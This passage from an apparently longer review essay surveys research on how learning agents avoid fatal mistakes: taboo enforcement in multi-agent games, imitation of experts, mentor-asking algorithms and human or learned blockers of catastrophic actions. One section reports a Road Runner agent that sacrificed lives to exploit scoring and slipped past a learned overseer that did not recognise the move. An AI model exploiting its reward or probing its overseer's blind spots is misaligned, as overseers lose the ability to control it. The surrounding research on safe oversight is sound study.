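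Each agent was a separate neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that change as it learns. It started with no built-in concept of a berry or a rule. It received the coloured pixels around it and chose whether to move, turn or fire a "punishing beam" at another agent.

Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three conditions:

- With no rule, agents could find out about the pink berries only from their own falling rewards.
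- With one taboo, an agent that ate a pink berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it could not see this itself. Any agent that hit it with the beam earned a reward, and the mark then disappeared.
- With two taboos, agents became marked for eating either a pink berry or one particular kind of harmless berry.

The table shows how many points agents gained or lost each time the beam hit someone.

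| Target | Agent that fires | Agent that is hit | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The first agent to hit a marked agent thus gained almost as many points as it would from eating four berries. But every hit lowered the group's total, so a taboo could raise that total only by preventing enough poisoning to outweigh the hits. Poison took 3 points off each berry an agent ate afterward, so a single punishment took away about as many points as poison did over 12 berries.

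### Punishment first, obedience later

Populations without a rule never learned to avoid the pink berries. They spent as much of their time poisoned late in training as they had early on. By the time the poison took effect, an agent had eaten many other berries, and nothing identified the pink one as the cause. The networks also learned from 100-step stretches of experience, so a pink berry and its effect would rarely have fallen within the same stretch. The agents also lacked a rat's inborn tendency to link illness to any new taste from the past few hours.

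Populations with a taboo learned in stages. They soon stopped firing at unmarked agents, which only lost them points. Then they got better at hitting marked agents, and punishments rose. They started eating fewer forbidden berries only after that, and punishments fell again because there were fewer offenders.

The payoffs explain why obedience came last. An agent that has not worked out the delayed effect of a pink berry sees a gain of 4 points for eating one and a loss of 35 if another agent hits the agent that ate it. Eating seems worthwhile unless the chance of punishment is above 4 in 35, or about 11%. The real threshold is lower, since the agent could usually find another berry nearby. An agent has little reason to obey while its neighbours are still clumsy at chasing and aiming.

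Once punishment was quick and likely, it solved the credit assignment problem because a large loss came soon after eating a poisonous berry. The agents could avoid pink berries without discovering that they were poisonous, much as a cook adds lime to maize without knowing about niacin. Populations with a taboo eventually earned more reward than those without one, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

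To test what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues put each one alone in a room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents from populations with a taboo tended to avoid a pink berry even though nobody was there to punish them, while agents from populations without one did not. The researchers had switched off learning for this test, so it doesn't show how long the avoidance would last if punishment stopped for good.

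### Why a pointless taboo helped

Populations with taboos on both a poisonous berry and a harmless one spent less time poisoned than populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry alone. This happened even though the extra taboo made agents give up a good food and spend time and points punishing each other over it. Early in training, the populations with two taboos ate more forbidden berries, as expected when two kinds are forbidden instead of one. Later they ate fewer, even counting both kinds together.

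Köster and colleagues call such taboos "silly rules" and think they help by giving agents practice at punishing. Agents need the same skill to chase and hit an offender whatever it ate, but they have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. A second taboo produces more offenders, so agents learn to punish well sooner. Eating a pink berry then brings a quicker and more certain penalty, which is easier to learn from.

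If this is right, populations that punished more early on should have suffered less poisoning later. The correlation between early punishment and later poisoning was strong (−0.79) in the 15 populations with one taboo, but in the 15 with two taboos it was only −0.39, which could easily be chance. Such correlations are also hard to interpret because each agent's actions affect the others. The comparison between one taboo and two is better evidence because the researchers chose which populations got the extra rule. It shows that the extra rule reduced poisoning, though not that practice was the only reason.

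The second taboo also made learning more stable. Some populations with one taboo learned to punish accurately but later went back to firing at unmarked agents, which lost them 55 points per hit. This did not happen in populations with two taboos. Training of this kind is often unstable, and Köster and colleagues could not say exactly why the extra taboo prevented the relapse.

The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. When the researchers divided training into ten equal parts, populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Later, these populations still avoided poison better but did not clearly earn more. The extra rule may have kept reducing their reward when they had little left to learn from it, or they may have avoided poison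 partly by moving more slowly, and so eaten less.

The benefit tended to be larger with more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison acted, which fits the idea that extra practice helps more when the problem is harder. But it did not grow steadily. It was largest with eight players, the number in the main experiment, and smaller with six, seven, nine or ten, so the main experiment may overstate how useful arbitrary rules are.

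Köster and colleagues do not claim that this benefit explains why people have harmless taboos, such as the one some Fijian women keep on freshwater eels. A rule can benefit a simulated group without that benefit being the reason human groups have it. They mention two other explanations. Arbitrary rules may show who belongs to a group, or people may keep them because they cannot tell which of their inherited rules matter. An earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues suggested that arbitrary rules, when they are easy to follow, also help by giving members more chances to see whether their group still enforces its rules. These explanations are compatible, and the berry game does not test them against each other.

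### What the designers supplied

The berry game's designers chose the taboo rather than leaving the agents to discover it. They knew that pink berries were poisonous and built in a mark that appeared every time an agent ate one. Köster and colleagues call this a clear limitation. If the designers had forbidden only a harmless berry, the agents would presumably have learned to avoid that one and gone on eating pink ones. The experiment therefore shows how a group can maintain a useful rule, but the group still needs another way to find out which food is poisonous.

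The berry game also rewards agents for punishing. In real life, someone who scolds a neighbour for eating a forbidden fish gets no automatic reward, and the neighbour may argue back. People might punish offenders because others would think badly of them if they did not, but the game has no penalty for failing to punish.

For the problem of fatal mistakes, the most important detail is that the poison did not kill. A poisoned agent earned less in the current round, then started a later one healthy, with everything it had learned. Training lasted about a billion steps, or roughly a million rounds, so the agents had many chances to eat pink berries. Even with a taboo, each agent learned by eating the berry and being punished. If eating one had permanently removed the agent, the punishment would have come too late to teach it anything. The agents also had no way to warn each other before the first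 bite, as a human parent can warn a child.

### Following an expert

An agent that copies an expert can, in principle, do the right thing the first time. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents to copy an expert in a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. The agents had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order that changed from one world to the next. They gained a point for each correct sphere and lost a point for each wrong one. An agent that picks an order at random has a one-in-three chance of being right with four spheres, but only one in 60 with six.

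During training, a scripted expert that knew the order moved around the same world as the agents. The agents got no reward for imitation itself, but they earned points by following the expert. The designers made the expert vanish at intervals so the agents had to remember the route, and added a training signal that encouraged them to track the expert's position. Agents trained without an expert, without memory or without this signal could not solve even part of the task.

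The team measured how much more an agent scored with an expert than alone, once with the expert present throughout and once with the expert leaving halfway. They divided each gain by the expert's own score and averaged the two. If the expert scores 20, an agent that scores 20 beside it, 10 when it leaves halfway and 0 alone gets (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. This agent can follow the expert but doesn't remember what the expert did. An agent that still scores 20 when the expert leaves halfway gets 1. The best trained agent reached 0.85 when following recordings of a human player in new, obstacle-free worlds with four spheres.

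The agent copied the expert very faithfully. Every world had two equally good routes, one the reverse of the other, and the expert showed only one. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the expert's direction. But the agent also followed the expert along wrong routes, and it kept repeating them after the expert had gone, even though it was losing points. Bhoopchand and colleagues think this happened because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts, and they suggest including unreliable ones in training.

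In these worlds, an agent that copies a bad example loses a few points and can always go on to the right sphere. The team lists "there are no irreversibilities" among the method's implicit assumptions. Copying this faithfully would be much more dangerous if one of the spheres destroyed the agent.

Copying can also leave a learner helpless once the expert has gone. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners looking for rewards of 25, 50 or 75 points in a grid of 100 squares with walls. An expert was present for the first 10 of 20 attempts. Some learners were biased towards moving closer to the expert. Others valued a move more highly after seeing the expert make it. Some learners in each group also built an internal map of where each move leads, and used it to rehearse routes other than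 the one they had just taken.

Each of the three experiments consisted of 1,000 simulations. While the expert was there, all the copiers did better than the best lone learners. After it left, those that had followed it without building a map did worse than comparable learners that had never had an expert, because they had seen little beyond the expert's own path. Followers with a map kept improving and eventually did best of all. Learners that had copied the value of the expert's moves kept up their performance with or without a map, as long as nothing else changed.

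Mistakes did little harm here as well. The learner lost 1 point for each step without a reward, and each attempt ended after 40 steps, so it could lose at most 40 points before starting again. The followers' collapse would matter more in a world with traps. An expert that walks around a trap also keeps its follower out of it, so the follower may not learn that the trap exists until it is alone.

### Doing better than the teacher

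Human traditions improve because some learners change what they inherit. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tried to reproduce this with successive generations of agents, each of which could watch the best agent from the previous generation. The older agent was always visible at first, then less and less often, until the younger agents had to act alone. The tasks were guessing a hidden sequence of digits, finding goals in the right order on a grid, and planning a short route through cities whose positions were partly hidden.

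In one version of the experiment, the agents' networks stayed fixed and each generation learned only by filling its memory. In another, each generation trained a new network from scratch. In both versions, the successive generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience. On the digit task, agents with one earlier generation to learn from outperformed a lone agent that had trained for as long as five generations. Cook and colleagues attribute this to lone learners settling too early on what they learned first. A new agent can use its predecessor's results without starting out committed to the same behavior.

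The agents also needed teachers that made mistakes. On the digit task, agents trained with very accurate teachers relied on them too much and added little of their own, while agents trained with very erratic teachers did not learn to watch them. The teachers that worked best on the grid were more accurate than those that worked best on the digit task, but still imperfect.

Ha and Jeong (2023), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, found a similar need for independent search. Their 100 agents looked for the best of 32,768 combinations, and each could see the solutions and scores of three others. During training, the agents first learned to copy the most common solution, then the best one. Finally they learned to copy a neighbour only if it was doing better than they were, and otherwise to search at random. Some independent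 search is needed because a group that only copies finds no new solutions. This final strategy averaged 83.0 points, compared with 77.5 for the best of 12 strategies from earlier work.

Neither study included an irreversible error. A wrong digit lowered the score by 1 point, and an agent that tried a poor combination could try another or copy a better one at the next step. If some choices were fatal, the independent search that lets each generation improve would also kill some of its members. If the next generation watched only the best survivor, it would not learn what had killed the others and might repeat their experiments.

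### Simulations in which foragers die

*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) describes one of the few recent experiments that combine death with learning from others. The simulated foragers find mushrooms that differ in up to six features, such as cap colour or the presence of spots, and a hidden rule determines which are edible. A forager starts with 5 points and can hold at most 10. It gains a point for eating an edible mushroom, loses one for eating a poisonous one, and loses a hundredth of a point each turn. If its points fall below zero, it dies and the simulation removes it.

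Half the mushrooms a new forager meets are poisonous. Eating five poisonous ones in a row would kill it, but if it refused every mushroom, it would starve after about 500 turns. This is a simple version of the dilemma facing anyone who has to eat unfamiliar food, although a single mistake never kills a forager with plenty of points.

Taylor-Davies varied how many of a mushroom's features the foragers could notice. In one experiment, two newcomers joined 100 foragers that learned only from their own meals. Only one of the newcomers also learned from the other foragers. Learning from others helped foragers live longest when they could notice a moderate number of features. When they noticed very few, the others knew too little to be worth copying, and when they noticed nearly all, they could learn well enough alone.

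Learning from others could even shorten a forager's life. This happened in the simplest worlds, with two or three features, when foragers noticed few of them and updated their beliefs using their neighbours' guesses. A wrong guess then affected later meals as well. Foragers that only copied what a neighbour did with the mushroom in front of them avoided this problem, because a bad example affected only one meal.

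Newborn foragers inherited a tendency to learn alone or from others, but none of their parents' knowledge. They also learned nothing from seeing a neighbour die. The model therefore helps explain when animals should copy each other, but it has no equivalent of a warning that outlives the person who first gave it.

*Language and Experience* (2025), a study of social learning in video games, includes example messages that warn the next player which colours to avoid, such as "you'll die if you touch yellow or orange". These warnings are closer to what a parent tells a child than a punishing beam is, because the learner can act on them before making the mistake. But unlike a poisoned forager, a player survives the character's death and can describe how it happened.

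In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents controlled by language models move around a grid looking for energy, and those that run out die and disappear. They can send messages to their neighbours and reproduce. However, their initial instructions include the fact that running out of energy is fatal, so they do not have to learn this from any agent's death.

The foragers in Lindström and colleagues' 2016 simulation were much simpler, but they were closer to the original problem because they could learn from seeing a neighbour die. However, the designers built in the ability to recognise a death and pass on what it meant. A harder test would be to put a deadly berry into a world like that of Köster and colleagues, remove every agent that ate it, and leave the survivors to work out what had happened and how to warn newcomers.

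## Learning safely by asking a mentor

An agent that can ask what to do can learn that something is poisonous without seeing a neighbour die from it. In computer science, a mentor is a person or system that shows a learning agent what it would do when the agent asks. An agent could stay as safe as its mentor by asking at every step, but this would save the mentor little work. Researchers have therefore studied how rarely an agent can ask and still avoid fatal mistakes.

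### Why an agent that tries everything is doomed

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied agents with an attractive guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In any world that a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does as well as anything could from its current position. They proved that an agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent is one that can no longer do anything that would destroy it. Incapacitation is still a bad outcome, because someone who has lost every means of harming himself has lost most other abilities too.

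The proof needs one assumption about the real world, called "No Heaven", which is that the agent cannot reach a position where it gets almost the highest possible reward forever. An agent in such a position could safely stop exploring.

Suppose an agent has tried something fifty times and it has gone badly every time. One possible world looks exactly like the real one so far, except that the fifty-first attempt brings the highest reward forever. If the agent never makes that attempt, it fails to meet its guarantee in that world. The same argument applies after fifty-one attempts, so the agent has to keep trying everything, including whatever can destroy it. If each dangerous attempt has a 1% chance of killing it, it has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving five hundred. With unlimited attempts, its chance of survival falls to zero.

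Asymptotic optimality is already a lenient standard, since even an agent trapped in Hell can meet it. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee and stopping exploration once the likely gain no longer justifies the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

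### Letting the mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Most of the time, Mentee does whatever it expects to bring the most reward. When it could learn a lot, it is more likely to let the mentor take over for a while, and it watches what the mentor does and what happens.

The probability of a handover depends on how much Mentee expects its beliefs to change, both about the world and about the mentor. Mentee starts with limited uncertainty, so it has a limited amount to learn, and the probability of a handover falls towards zero. By then, it can predict accurately what would happen if it behaved like the mentor. If its own plans kept turning out worse, it would notice and change them. In the long run, Mentee therefore does at least as well as the mentor and may do better.

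The researchers tested a simplified version on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 most of the time, while about a fifth held traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose on about 7% of steps. The comparison was unequal because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. But it shows that a mentor who doesn't know how to earn rewards can still be very useful.

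Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration. When it follows its own plan, it can still generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap.

Cohen and colleagues also considered letting the mentor veto dangerous actions. They think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger, but a mentor may avoid a dangerous course of action only because it is complicated or unfamiliar. A Tukanoan cook who always lets her cassava mash rest protects anyone who copies her, but she might not object if a learner suggested skipping the wait.

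### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set reward aside and asked only how an agent can avoid an irreversible error. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows the right action according to its own policy. The payoff for a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, assuming that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs:

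chance of survival = payoff 1 × payoff 2 × … × payoff T

Small, repeated risks compound quickly. Someone with a 99.9% chance of surviving each day has only about a 2.6% chance of surviving ten years.

Regret is how much worse a learner does than a reference policy. Here it is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. If the mentor would survive 95% of the time and the agent 90%, the regret is five percentage points. Most learning theory only requires the average regret per round to shrink, but one death in a million rounds hardly changes the average. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, and the agent to ask the mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds.

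The agent never sees its payoffs. Someone who eats a doubtful mushroom and survives doesn't find out whether the risk was 1% or 40%. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization:

loss in payoff from using the mentor's answer to a similar situation ≤ L × distance between the situations

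L is a fixed limit on how quickly the risk can grow with distance. If L is one percentage point per millimetre, relying on an answer about a berry 2 mm smaller adds at most two points of risk.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

An agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to die, even with a perfect mentor and local generalization. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove this by constructing a world where each answer is useful only in situations very similar to the one the agent asked about.

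Situations in this world are random points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. The agent has two possible actions. In each section, one is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer which is safe in the next section from which is safe in this one. The risky action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the risk never changes suddenly and local generalization holds.

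Suppose L is 1, there are 30,000 sections, and an agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has answers for at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in at least 96% of rounds, and about half its guesses are wrong. It makes about 483,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of one in 120,000. Its chance of surviving all of them is about 2%, while the mentor would be certain to survive.

The agent could ask one question in each section, but it would then fail in a world with more sections. More sections also make each mistake less dangerous, but if there are far more sections than questions and far fewer sections than rounds, the agent still has to guess in almost every section, and the small risks still add up. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's chance of survival approaches zero, even if it knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

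### Mentors whose rules an agent can learn

The agent fails on the sections because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut, Zhu and Russell get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn. They use two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.

The VC dimension of a class of policies, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of situations for which those policies can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "eat berries up to a certain size and refuse larger ones" has a VC dimension of 1. Depending on the size limit, a single berry can be eaten or refused, but no limit allows eating the larger of two berries while refusing the smaller. In the world of sections, the VC dimension is infinite, because the mentor's policy can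 give any combination of answers across any number of sections.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the situations can force on even the best learner. It is infinite for the size rules if sizes can be measured with unlimited precision. After the mentor has eaten a 10 mm berry and refused a 12 mm one, the opponent can present an 11 mm berry and make the learner's guess wrong, whatever it is. The opponent can then repeat this forever, each time with a berry in the middle of the remaining gap.

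The positive result holds if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. It also holds if the class has a finite VC dimension and the opponent is a smoothed adversary, which chooses only the probabilities of different situations and may not concentrate them too much. For example, it might be allowed to make any range of sizes at most ten times as likely as under an even spread. Once the gap is a thousandth of the whole range, the next berry falls into it at most 1% of the time. A forager meets berries roughly as they happen to grow, so assuming a smoothed adversary seems reasonable for food, but less so if someone is trying to deceive the learner.

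### Deciding when to ask

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar situations. In each round, it works as follows:

1. The ordinary learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It picks one at random, favouring those with higher weights, and proposes that policy's action.
2. The agent looks through its recorded answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
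3. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action without asking.
4. Otherwise, it asks, does what the mentor would do, and records the answer.
5. In a small, random share of rounds, it asks anyway and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the mentor.

Suppose berries differ only in size, the threshold is 1 mm, and the agent has seen the mentor eat an 8 mm berry and refuse a 14 mm one. The agent then meets five more berries and asks no random questions in between.

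| New berry | Proposal | Nearest recorded berry with that answer | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 mm | Eat | 8 mm | 0.6 mm | Eats without asking |
| 13.5 mm | Eat | 8 mm | 5.5 mm | Asks, and the mentor refuses |
| 13.2 mm | Refuse | 13.5 mm | 0.3 mm | Refuses without asking |
| 11 mm | Eat | 8 mm | 3 mm | Asks, and the mentor eats |
| 11.7 mm | Eat | 11 mm | 0.7 mm | Eats without asking |

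The 13.5 mm berry is only half a millimetre smaller than a recorded one, but the mentor refused that one, so the similarity gives the agent no reason to eat. If the mentor refuses everything above 11.5 mm, the agent makes a mistake with the last berry. With L at one percentage point per millimetre, this mistake adds at most 0.7 percentage points of risk.

The ordinary learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits how dangerous each one can be. Ten mistakes with a threshold of 1 mm add at most ten percentage points of risk in total. Halving the threshold halves this limit but makes the agent ask more questions. A longer run needs a smaller threshold, so the algorithm sets the threshold according to the planned number of rounds.

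### Earning reward as well

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. In their 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to an agent that must also earn reward in a world where its actions determine which situations it faces next. Nobody resets the agent, and it can't leave some places once it enters them. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place and each acts on its own choices. An agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven therefore loses reward relative to the mentor in every later round.

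They show that an agent with a good enough guarantee against catastrophe will also get nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm. An agent can get less reward by ending up in worse places than the mentor or by choosing worse actions where it is. Local generalization now means that using the mentor's answer to a similar situation leads to nearly the same places, with nearly the same probabilities, as using the mentor's answer to the current one. So if the agent's mistakes are few and small, it can't drift far from where the mentor would have gone. The total loss of reward is at most about T times the loss in the catastrophe problem. Since that loss shrinks as T grows, the average loss of reward per round approaches zero.

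The bounds depend heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both the total loss of reward and the number of questions grow at most like

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

For one feature, this is T^(3/4). Assuming the constants are 1, the table shows the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor, and how many rounds it takes for that share to fall to 1%. The average loss of reward per round follows the same pattern.

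| Features | Share of rounds with a question, after a million rounds | Rounds needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

The numbers grow so quickly because the agent needs recorded answers close to almost everything it might meet. On a scale of 20 mm, ten well-spaced answers put every berry within 1 mm of one. With two features on the same scale, the agent needs at least 100 answers, and with ten features it needs at least ten billion, while a camera image has thousands of features.

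These are upper limits, and an agent in a particular world might need far fewer questions. For the catastrophe problem, the 2024 algorithm's regret falls at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n + 1)), and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)). With one feature, a million rounds and constants of 1, those limits are 1% regret and questions in 10% of rounds. The 2026 limits are about 3% for both, so they allow a little more risk in exchange for fewer questions.

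Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to weigh a very large number of candidate policies, and it learns only by asking the mentor questions. They suggest giving it examples at the start, so the mentor would not have to cover everything. A child who has watched adults eat for years before gathering food alone already has many such examples.

### A safe mentor with poor judgement

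An agent that aims only to match its mentor may inherit the mentor's bad habits. If the mentor eats only the dullest of forty-nine harmless foods, an agent that copies this diet has zero regret relative to the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead compares the agent with the best possible policy, and shows that the agent can perform nearly as well as that policy with an imperfect adviser.

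The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every situation it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. An adviser that picks at random among safe foods meets both conditions. An agent that always deferred to this adviser would eat badly, but an agent can instead learn from the adviser which foods are safe and work out for itself which is best.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It regularly picks one according to their current probabilities and plans as if it were true. Before acting, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the adviser act and updates its beliefs. It also drops hypotheses that have become very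 unlikely, so that remote possibilities don't keep it asking forever.

If the agent plans over about N steps, its average loss per step shrinks like N^(−1/4), and the number of times it defers to the adviser grows like N^(1/4). If both constant factors were 1, an agent planning over a hundred million steps would have an average loss of 1% and defer about a hundred times. The real constants grow with the numbers of hypotheses and actions and can be large.

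This result is stronger than matching the mentor, but Kosoy proves it only for finite numbers of situations, actions and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent with a finite number of situations can eventually ask about all of them, whereas a real agent never meets exactly the same situation twice.

### When the assumptions fail

A mentor who doesn't know about a danger cannot protect the agent from it. For more than two thousand years, a herbalist acting as mentor could have recommended Aristolochia, and an agent that imitated the herbalist perfectly would have had zero regret and still developed cancer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want every high-stakes use to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid uses for which no such mentor exists. This advice is sensible, but following it requires someone to know how safe the mentor is.

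Kosoy's agent is especially vulnerable to a mistaken adviser because it treats anything the adviser does as proven safe. If it saw the adviser eat a slow poison once, it could add the poison to its own diet.

The agent also needs a sound measure of similarity. An immigrant who picked a death cap in California because it looked like a mushroom from home had a good mentor but applied the lesson to the wrong species. If the measure ignores the features that distinguish the two mushrooms, the distance between them is close to zero and the agent doesn't ask its mentor. A measure that treats harmless differences as important makes the agent ask too often.

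Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would treat the two spots as very different. The assumption would then hold in theory, but whoever designs the measure must already know where the danger begins. The agent needs only the distance from each situation to the nearest recorded answer, not a complete description of the situation. But Plaut and colleagues compare knowing this distance to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

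In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that could ask a mentor for help while playing CoinRun, a video game in which the character has to reach a coin. An agent can learn a different goal that happens to work in training, such as running to the end of the level, and then fail when the coin is somewhere else. Asking for help consistently improved performance. But methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did so only after the agent had already made mistakes, which would be too late if the mistakes were fatal. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so the agent lacked the information it needed to notice that the coin had moved.

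The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. An agent can wait for advice before eating a berry, but not while driving a car on an icy road. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists factors that rules for handing over control must consider, including delays, the overhead of coordination, whether an action is reversible and whether a human is available. The mathematical models of asking assume that the mentor is always available.

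This theory does not let an agent learn from bad experiences that it survives. Plaut and colleagues give food poisoning as an example of such an experience, one that could make a learner more careful, and say that their model leaves it out. A rat that nibbles a new food and waits can learn about many poisons without asking anyone, so an agent that could do the same might need to ask far fewer questions.

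### A human who blocks dangerous moves

In earlier experiments, a human watched an agent and stepped in without being asked. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari games. They defined three events as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The human could prevent each of these at the last moment, and so didn't need to be good at the games.

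For about four and a half hours, the human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the human's decisions. The Blocker then took over from the human, and the agent continued training at full speed.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames.

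In Road Runner, the agent could score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where scoring was easier than on the second. An early Blocker worked well until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not recognise this as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the human's 20,000 recorded decisions and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. But a learner that benefits from a forbidden action will keep finding situations that its overseer has never seen.

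Human time was the other problem. Saunders and colleagues estimated it with a simple formula:

human time = time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days. A girl learning to make cassava bread has a similar difficulty, since she hardly ever sees anyone poisoned. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching.

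### Agents that forget what killed them

After an initial period in which a human blocked catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues also tried only penalising them. The agents became safer but never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, an agent that had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen occasionally returned there. It stopped returning when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. The agent seems to have lost what it had learned about catastrophes as it continued learning from games without them.

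Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had already described this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). In their simplest example, a player on a hill gets more reward the higher he stands but dies if he goes over the edge. An ordinary agent soon learns to stop in time, but with more training it goes back to always walking uphill and falls off again.

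Their solution is a second neural network, which they call a fear model. Each time the agent suffers a catastrophe, the program stores the last few situations before it in a permanent collection of dangers. The fear model learns to tell these from safe situations and estimates the probability that a catastrophe is near. The agent then learns from a lower target:

target = reward now + best expected future reward − fear factor × estimated danger

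On the hill, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The warning also had to come early enough. In a game where the agent balances a pole on a cart, some agents learned to fear only the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to save it. In the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher. They also died less often in Asteroids, but about as often as before in Seaquest.

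A fear model works somewhat like a rat's taste aversion, since it preserves the memory of a bad experience after such experiences stop. Like the rat, the agent has to survive the experience first. A fear model can therefore prevent a second death in a video game, where the agent can restart, but it can't prevent a first death in settings where death is permanent.

### Tests of asking in 2025 and 2026

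In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, using 19 test environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent mastered easier versions of a task alone, then faced harder or unfamiliar versions with an expert it had never worked with. At each step, it decided whether to act itself or let the expert act, which carried a penalty.

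No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In ten environments, methods that asked when the agent was unsure of its action did significantly better than a method that asked when it detected an unfamiliar situation. Danesh and colleagues also trained policies with access to the expert and the test tasks, which a real agent would not have in advance. These policies did much better than the other methods in ten environments, so the methods could be improved a lot.

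This result counts against algorithms that depend on recognising unfamiliar situations, although the researchers tested only one kind of detector. The scores measured average reward minus a penalty for getting help. An agent that asks at random can do well on such a measure, but a forager using that strategy could still eat a deadly berry in a round when it doesn't ask. A benchmark for fatal mistakes would have to count how often the agent failed to ask when it needed help. The experts were also computer programs, so the tests do not show how well agents would work with people who get tired or are slow to answer.

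Robotics researchers are trying to give some of the mentor's work to a second learner. People who supervise robots usually have to watch constantly, decide when to step in and demonstrate the correction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an "intervention agent" that learns to do all three alongside the robot, and also decides when to give back control. A human can still take over in an emergency. This could save a lot of human time, but the second learner, like the Blocker in Road Runner, may be unprepared for a new danger for the same reason as the first. The human therefore matters most in the rare situations that neither learner has met, and must notice the danger in time after hours with nothing to do.

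## Language-model agents and actions that cannot be undone

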